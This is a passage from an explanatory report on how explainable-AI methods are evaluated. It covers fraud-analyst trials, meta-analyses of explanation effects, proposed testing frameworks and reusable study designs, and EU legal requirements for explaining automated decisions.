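| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% ± 2.8 | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% ± 2.9 | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 |
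| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% ± 2.8 | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% ± 2.9 | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 |

This time the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points and saved 28 seconds per order, and both gains were statistically significant. About 22 of those seconds were saved by escalating fewer orders, because each escalation added ten minutes. The small improvement in PDR was not significant.

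No explanation method significantly improved PDR or accuracy over the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by 16 and 14 seconds respectively. Random features did about as well as the real explanations, so there was no sign that the content of the explanations helped.

The table also shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. Approving every order would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. If all orders had the same value, approving every order would also have produced a PDR of about 13%, worse than the PDR in any condition. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest PDR, although its PDR did not differ significantly from the others.

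The experiment is weaker evidence that explanations have no effect on money lost. Even if every order had the same value, the 90% margin of error on each PDR would be nearly 2 points either way, and differences in value make it wider. The experiment could have missed a benefit or harm of a point or two. The analysts caught fewer frauds with each of the three explanation methods than with the score alone, but with only about 75 frauds in each condition, the difference could be due to chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried a range of other weights in the PDR formula, and none produced a significant difference between conditions.

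The analysts' opinions did not predict their performance. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone, but they did not escalate fewer orders with LIME. Their opinions of the methods also seem to have changed. In the first experiment, they rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, but in the second they were most confident with it. However, they were asked different questions in the two experiments, and their confidence tended to rise as the second went on.

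### What could explain the reversal

The results on explanations differ less between the two experiments than they seem to, because neither experiment found a reliable gain in accuracy over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations in the first experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. The clearest reversal is in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second.

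Part of the change in accuracy comes from the difference in fraud rate alone. In both experiments, the analysts were much better at approving good orders than at catching frauds, so their accuracy is higher on a sample with fewer frauds. The table shows what accuracy in the first experiment would have been if 15% of the orders had been fraudulent and the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and approved the same share of good orders. For data only, this is 0.15 × 35.9% + 0.85 × 84.3% = 77.0%.

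| Information shown | Accuracy with 50% fraud (observed) | Accuracy with 15% fraud (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% |

If the orders had included fraud at the real rate, explanations would have scored better than data only, even if the analysts had behaved the same way. One of the first experiment's main results therefore depended on how the researchers chose the orders.

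The score would still have lowered accuracy by about 5 points, so either the fraud rate must have changed the analysts' behaviour or something else must have mattered too. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected few frauds may have done worse on a sample in which half the orders were fraudulent. Being able to escalate orders may have changed how they handled the rest. The analysts also had more practice by the second experiment, and they saw different orders. Chance could have contributed too, since the first experiment had only 200 orders in each condition without explanations.

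Three other changes cannot explain the reversal in accuracy. Both experiments reported accuracy, so the new measure is not the cause. Counting escalated orders as correct helped the data-only condition most, because analysts escalated 5.9% of orders in that condition and 2.2% with the score. The placebo conditions came last, so they could not have affected the earlier ones.

The fraud rate, the escalation option, practice and the choice of orders all changed together, so nobody can separate their effects. In both experiments, the analysts also saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice or tiredness could look like an effect of the added information. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that small design choices can change a trial's result. The two experiments support this for the fraud rate but do not show how much the other choices mattered.

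### What many trials show together

In the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people chose between options, for example when judging whether a mushroom was edible or whether a borrower would repay a loan. To put results from different tasks on one scale, Haag used the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

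Adding explanations to AI predictions improved performance by 0.09 on this scale (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person with only the predictions about 52.5% of the time. Predictions and explanations together improved performance by 0.52 over no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions.

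Even the small gain from explanations may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example from how researchers assigned people to groups or reported results, but only 0.05 in studies with a low risk. When Haag excluded the high-risk studies, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

An average near zero could mean that explanations make little difference anywhere, or that they help in some uses and do harm in others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) measured this spread in a smaller set of studies. Its average of 0.07 was similar to Haag's, but its prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study would fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. At the low end, a person with explanations would beat a person without them only about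 34% of the time, and at the high end, about 70%. A hospital or lender could therefore learn very little from this average about how explanations would affect its own staff.

Haag's larger set of studies suggests the spread may be narrower. Sampling error could not explain about half of the variation between results, but that share fell to 15% without five unusual results. However, removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, and those five may come from uses in which explanations really help or harm people.

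The kind of explanation did not account for the differences. Haag's averages of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals did not differ significantly. Haag suggests that the results depend instead on how well an explanation fits the task. That would agree with the case for separate tests, but the meta-analysis did not measure fit.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested heatmaps on experts doing real-world tasks. In manufacturing, the median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps than with AI predictions alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) used rules to explain predictions about people's income and whether defendants would reoffend, and found no significant gain over the predictions alone. The results may differ because an expert can immediately check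 the place a heatmap points to, while a rule or a list of risk factors gives people more to read. But the trials also differed in their participants, tasks and AI systems, so comparing them cannot show whether the form of explanation made the difference.

In *Comparing Implementations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using End-User Evaluations*, Ronckers, Conijn and Snijders (2024) planned a review of trials that compare explanations with one another. They decided in advance not to combine the results in a meta-analysis because they expected the trials to be too different.

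### The cost of realistic trials

Realistic trials are expensive and usually small, which makes it hard to test every explanation on its real users, even if results depend heavily on the setting. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that requiring such trials could slow the development of new methods, and they hope for cheaper tests that correctly predict results in real use.

The fraud experiments show how hard it is to get enough data. The three analysts were the only ones the partner organisation had, so the researchers could not assign different people to different conditions. The second experiment would have needed about 2,000 orders per condition, four times as many as it used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change in accuracy.

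Realistic trials are also tied to one organisation. The fraud results come from one retailer, one model and one way of displaying explanations, and they cover only orders the model was uncertain about. They may not even apply to the same analysts all year. In interviews, the analysts said their priorities vary between clients and that they may have to work faster at busy times such as Black Friday.

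The second experiment was not completely realistic either. One analyst found it less stressful than normal work, and at least some analysts seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would have on the job. They also received no feedback on their decisions. They do get feedback at work, and it might have helped them learn to use the explanations better.

These are good reasons not to generalise from one realistic trial, but they do not make a proxy task more informative about real decisions. A realistic trial may also take less time than it seems. The decision times in the second experiment add up to about 61 hours, including the penalties for escalation. Persuading a company to share its model, data and staff is probably harder than finding the time.

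### One set of methods across several uses

To find out how far results carry over, researchers would need to test the same explanation methods in several uses with the same trial design. Haag describes two studies that partly did this, though each compared only two settings. Ma and colleagues tested four attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on decisions about credit and reoffending, and found that the effect on accuracy depended on the method. Gombolay and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation for neurological diagnosis on the general public and on people with medical training, and found no consistent benefit.

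A larger trial could cover fraud review, lending, medical diagnosis and factory inspection. In each, the real staff would work on a realistic mix of cases with the data alone, with the model's prediction, with each explanation method and with a placebo explanation. The researchers would assign these conditions at random, or vary their order if there were too few staff. Before the trial, they would choose a measure of loss for each use, such as PDR for fraud. They would then convert the results to a common scale.

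The staff and a group of crowd workers could also do a proxy task. The researchers could then check whether these cheaper tests rank the methods in the same order as the real decisions do. At one site, they could vary the fraud rate and the escalation option separately to see how much each contributed to the reversal between the fraud experiments.

Researchers would also need to repeat the test for at least one use at other organisations, because results vary even when the use stays the same. Suppose SHAP beats counterfactuals by 0.2 standard deviations in fraud review and loses to them by 0.1 in lending, a difference of 0.3. If fraud review results typically differ by 0.3 between retailers, the gap between the two uses is no evidence that they need different explanations. If fraud review results typically differ by only 0.05, the gap is probably real, and a lender should not choose its explanations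 from the results of a fraud trial.

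## What can be standardised if no single procedure can

A lender that cannot rely on a retailer's results can still use the retailer's methods. Several groups of researchers have proposed standardising one part of an evaluation and letting the rest vary with the use case. Their proposals cover which component each test examines, the order of the tests, the written record, and the design of studies with people.

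### Testing the parts separately

Sokol and Vogt point out that an explanation system has several parts. An algorithm extracts information from the model, a letter or chart presents it, and a communication protocol determines how the explanation reaches the recipient and what happens if they have questions. If a trial of the whole system fails, the result may not show which part failed.

They would therefore test the algorithm's output by computation, and test the presentation and delivery on people in the intended context. They compare this to software testing, in which programmers test each component alone (unit tests), then in larger modules (integration tests), then as a complete application (system tests), and finally against what users need (acceptance tests). The table applies the idea to the refused loan.

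| Test | Question | Who or what answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Does the score reach 600 if card use falls to 45%, as the counterfactual states? | The lender's model |
| Unit | Do people understand "share of card limit in use"? | Members of the public |
| Integration | Are the numbers and signs still right after a language model turns SHAP values into sentences? | A program |
| System | Does the whole process produce an accurate, readable letter for every kind of refusal? | A program and some readers |
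| Acceptance | Can refused applicants find errors in their files or plan a better application? | Refused applicants |

Presentation alone can matter a great deal. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Li Fuxin and colleagues of diagrams that explain image classifiers. People took 140% longer to study these diagrams and answer questions than with ordinary heatmaps. When the researchers added interactive arrows to the diagrams, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%.

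But parts that each work on their own can still fail when combined. The sentence "your card use cost you 45 points" is correct for the refused applicant and easy to read. Cutting card use to 40% would win back those 45 points, and paying off the whole card would add 85. The applicant might still conclude from the sentence that they would have to pay off the whole card to get the 45 points back.

Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, planned a way to detect such mistakes. In their example, an explanation gives the applicant's income as the reason for a refusal. Participants then say whether a higher monthly repayment would change the decision. The correct answer is "can't say", because the explanation doesn't mention repayments.

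The same team's *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of this kind with 200 people. All the explanations were faithful, because the researchers took them directly from simple, transparent models. People understood charts of feature importance and of the model's decision boundary better than the other explanations, but they also drew more unsupported conclusions from them. People who drew such conclusions tended to be overconfident. A test of presentation should therefore include questions that people cannot answer from the explanation, as the trial in *Explanation Navigator* did.

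### Why effective but incorrect explanations are dangerous

Separate tests show whether the information is correct and whether its delivery is effective. Sokol and Vogt combine the two results into four cases, illustrated here with invented letters to the refused applicant.

| | Effective delivery | Ineffective delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The applicant learns that a card use of 45% would have been enough | The applicant receives the same advice but cannot follow it |
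| Incorrect | The applicant believes that earning $45,000 would have been enough | The applicant receives the same wrong advice but cannot follow it |

An incorrect explanation that people understand and believe is more dangerous than a correct one that nobody understands, because people act on it. The applicant who believes the wrong letter might take on extra work, apply again with an income of $45,000, and be refused again with a score of 570. That letter would still do well in a trial that measured only how clear and convincing the letters were.

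The separation also helps when someone rejects a correct explanation. If the evaluator has already checked it against the model, then either the model relies on a coincidence in its training data or the person is wrong about what predicts the outcome.

### Whether a new counterfactual algorithm needs a user study

Sokol and Vogt expect their framework to spare researchers unnecessary user studies. They argue that a new algorithm for an established type of explanation needs only computational tests. Their example is counterfactual explanations, which they consider already thoroughly tested with people.

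This is convincing for an algorithm that finds the same counterfactuals faster, because people would receive the same letters as before. But a new algorithm often changes which counterfactual they receive. For the applicant, one algorithm might return a cut in card use to 45%, and another an income of $60,000. Both are correct, so a test of correctness cannot distinguish between them.

Sokol and Vogt would also compute qualities that matter to users, such as whether the applicant can make the suggested change. However, Liedeker and colleagues found that common metrics for counterfactuals are only weakly related to people's ratings, and that the relationship differs between datasets. Some indirect evidence also comes from Xuan and colleagues, who found that people understood counterfactuals less well than charts of feature importance, although the counterfactuals misled them less. Researchers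 therefore cannot assume that people understand a type of explanation just because it is well established.

A reasonable version of the rule would exempt a new algorithm only if its explanations closely resemble ones that researchers have already tested for the same use. Otherwise, the algorithm would need at least a small trial.

Sokol and Vogt hope that researchers will build a library of tested components. They leave templates, protocols and study designs to future work, and they give no evidence that testing components separately leads to better explanations.

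### A fixed order of tests

Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration propose a fixed order of tests for explanations in AI-enabled medical devices. This is a research proposal, not a regulatory requirement.

| Order | Criterion | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consistency | Does the explanation stay similar when the input changes slightly, for example because a patient moved? |
| 2 | Plausibility | Does it match what a medical expert would point to? |
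| 3 | Fidelity | Does it reflect what the model used? |
| 4 | Usefulness | Does it help clinicians do the task better or faster? |

Consistency comes first because clinicians cannot rely on an explanation that changes erratically. Researchers can test the first three criteria on existing data, but testing the fourth, usefulness, takes medical professionals' time. Only explanations that pass the first three tests are tested for usefulness.

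Developers using the framework have to set and justify their own pass marks for each application, since one device may need high consistency and another high fidelity. They record the results on a scorecard, along with the intended users, the task and the known limitations.

Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known position. They compared heatmaps from two methods. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network and measures the effect, while Eigen CAM shows the main patterns in the network's internal activity. The heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers reduced the X-ray dose or rotated the image, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. One of the rotations was 50 degrees, which is a large change. Ablation CAM did better on plausibility and fidelity.

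The team did not test usefulness, so the demonstration cannot show whether the first three tests select the explanations that help clinicians most.

That is doubtful, because the proposed order tests plausibility before fidelity. Lago and colleagues themselves describe a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the image background to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A heatmap that highlights this information is faithful but implausible. It would fail the second test, plausibility, and never reach a clinician, even though it would give the clinician a very good reason not to trust the model.

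The order could also favour a plausible explanation that has little to do with the model. A program that finds lesions without using the model could score very well on consistency and plausibility. Only the fidelity test would reveal the problem, and the developer decides how strict that test is.

Testing fidelity before plausibility would reduce both problems. A faithful but implausible explanation would then count as a warning about the model, not as a failed explanation. Stumpf and colleagues also recommend computational tests before user studies, but they would check fidelity and stability first. Researchers could send clinicians a random sample of the rejected explanations to find out what screening misses.

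### A standard record

In May 2026, Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed standardising how researchers document a metric rather than which metric they use. Their XAI Evaluation Card is a form for anyone who introduces a new metric. Its twelve fields, grouped into four sections, address five gaps they found in their review of surveys.

| Section | Fields | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, target properties, level of evaluation (functionally-, human- or application-grounded) | Researchers introduce metrics without stating which property they measure |
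| Scope and context | Type of model, data and explanation; assumptions | They report results without stating where those results are valid |
| Implementation and validation | Available code, validation evidence, gaming risk, known failure cases | Few new metrics come with an analysis of how sensitive or stable they are, and many have no code |
| Relationships and limitations | Related metrics, handling of disagreements, limitations | Researchers rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics |

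The field for disagreements requires researchers to connect a metric to a use. In the worked example, Gipiškis and Kurasova recommend prioritising the deletion test over an insertion test if the user needs to know which features the model cannot work without, as in a safety audit. The field for gaming risk is also useful because a metric's inventor is well placed to know how a bad explanation could score well.

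The form has no field for the direction of the score and no separate field for the baseline, so two teams could follow the same worked example and get opposite results. The example describes a high score as good, but in the original version of this test a lower score is better, because the area under the curve is small when the model's confidence falls quickly. The example also mentions zeros, averages and blurring as possible baselines without choosing one, although the choice can reverse a ranking.

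Studies could also record which part of an explanation each measurement examines. In *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) classify measurements by whether they examine how the method generates the explanation, what it contains, its format, or how it reaches the user. They found that researchers sometimes give similar properties different names because they measure them in different ways. For example, one survey used one name for how many cases an explanation covers when researchers measure this without users, and another when they measure it in a user study.

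There is no evidence yet that the card improves research. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest adding it to conferences' reproducibility checklists, starting with workshops, and letting language models draft the factual fields. They note that similar forms for models and datasets have become common, which makes adoption plausible but doesn't show that the card would make results easier to reproduce. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same metric, giving only half of them a card, and comparing how closely scores agree within each group.

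### Reusable designs for studies with people

Replications are rare in explainable AI, as Nava Tintarev noted at the Dagstuhl seminar in 2025. The participants worked on study designs that other researchers could reuse. Stumpf and colleagues describe three such designs, each for a different purpose.

| | Tumour images | Hiring | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve a model | Assess whether a model is fair | Make a decision |
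| Participants | Medical experts | Applicants, hiring managers and watchdogs | Nurses |
| Task | Correct the model's labels for 20 images, about 3 of them wrong | Look at an interface and answer a questionnaire | Choose which patient gets a free bed, before and after seeing the AI's advice |
| Comparison | The same task without explanations | Different interfaces | The AI's advice without explanations |
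| Main measures | The experts' accuracy and the model's accuracy after retraining | Perceived fairness, understanding and trust | Correct choices and appropriate reliance on the AI |

The intensive care design is the most complete. Nurses first decide without the AI, so researchers can see who changes their mind. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and the researchers report results separately for the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. A lender could keep this structure and replace the patients with loan applications.

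The other two designs need more work. In the tumour study, an expert who finds every mistake corrects only about three labels, which is unlikely to improve a retrained network measurably. The hiring study calls for six interfaces that combine three types of explanation with a second factor, but Stumpf and colleagues don't name that factor. The study also depends heavily on whether people think the system is fair. A better test would include a model with a known bias and measure whether participants notice it.

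They also list self-reported trust as one of the most important measures for auditing. But a good explanation of an unfair model should make an auditor trust it less, so a higher trust rating is not always better. None of the three designs comes with results.

*An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI* (Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral, 2023) provides software as well as a study design. Researchers choose a type of evaluation, the audience and one or more of nine goals, such as helping people make good decisions or find faults. They then pick one of four tasks, such as choosing between explanations or predicting the model's output. The software generates a questionnaire with instructions, a worked example and a comprehension check, and a second program analyses the answers. Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral also tell researchers to state their hypotheses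 and register their plan before they start.

Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral tried the software in two small studies in which people used decision trees to classify wines. In the first, 13 participants, mostly computer science students, classified wines more accurately with a five-layer tree than with a three-layer one. They also took longer, averaging 41 seconds per question instead of 30. The two researchers conclude that people understood the classifier better with the larger tree. This is weak evidence, because the 65 answers came from only 13 people, and following the branches of a tree does not require understanding the model as a whole.

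The second study also collected opinions of the framework. Of 47 students, 38 passed the comprehension check and continued. About two thirds of the 38 agreed that they were confident in the tool and that its outputs were predictable. 87% agreed that the explanations had helped them understand decision trees, but this is weak evidence about the framework. A better trial would ask some researchers to design a study with the framework and others to design one without it, then have independent experts look for flaws in both sets of designs.

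The software makes it easier to run studies in the same way, but it does not guarantee good ones. None of its three set-up questions is about a comparison group, and a researcher could use it to produce a well-organised satisfaction survey without placebo explanations.

### What laws and standards require

A regulator or standards body could make a particular test compulsory. In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a voluntary technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO, 2025). According to the abstract of the British edition, BSI's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, the specification describes methods and gives guidance on which objectives they suit. About two of its more than 60 pages deal with evaluating the part of a system that provides explanations. An ISO draft from March 2025 lists over-interpretation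 and excessive persuasion among its concerns, both of which arise when people understand an explanation too readily. Such guidance can help a developer choose a test, but it is not a common protocol.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly harms their interests. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article describes the explanation required but gives no procedure for testing it. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

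Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment now in force has moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by safety laws. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act with a general start date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it is uncertain whether a refused applicant can rely on it before the postponed rules apply. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the need for standards as a reason for the delay, and those standards could still include a test of explanations.

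An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions that a computer makes alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. Its information suggested that her credit standing was very good, although it had actually assessed her as unable to pay.

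An expert in the Austrian proceedings thought the company should disclose the formula, the values it had used, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the information. The Court held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, in a form that lets the person understand and contest the decision. It held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because they are not concise and intelligible.

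The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be faithful, intelligible and useful for contesting a decision, but it does not specify how to measure these qualities. A lender could check faithfulness by comparing each letter with the model's calculations, which would catch a letter that described a refused applicant's credit standing as very good. To check intelligibility, it could ask people with no technical training what the letter does and does not tell them. To check usefulness, it could put a wrong figure in some fictitious credit files and see whether people who read the letters notice the mistake and challenge the refusal.
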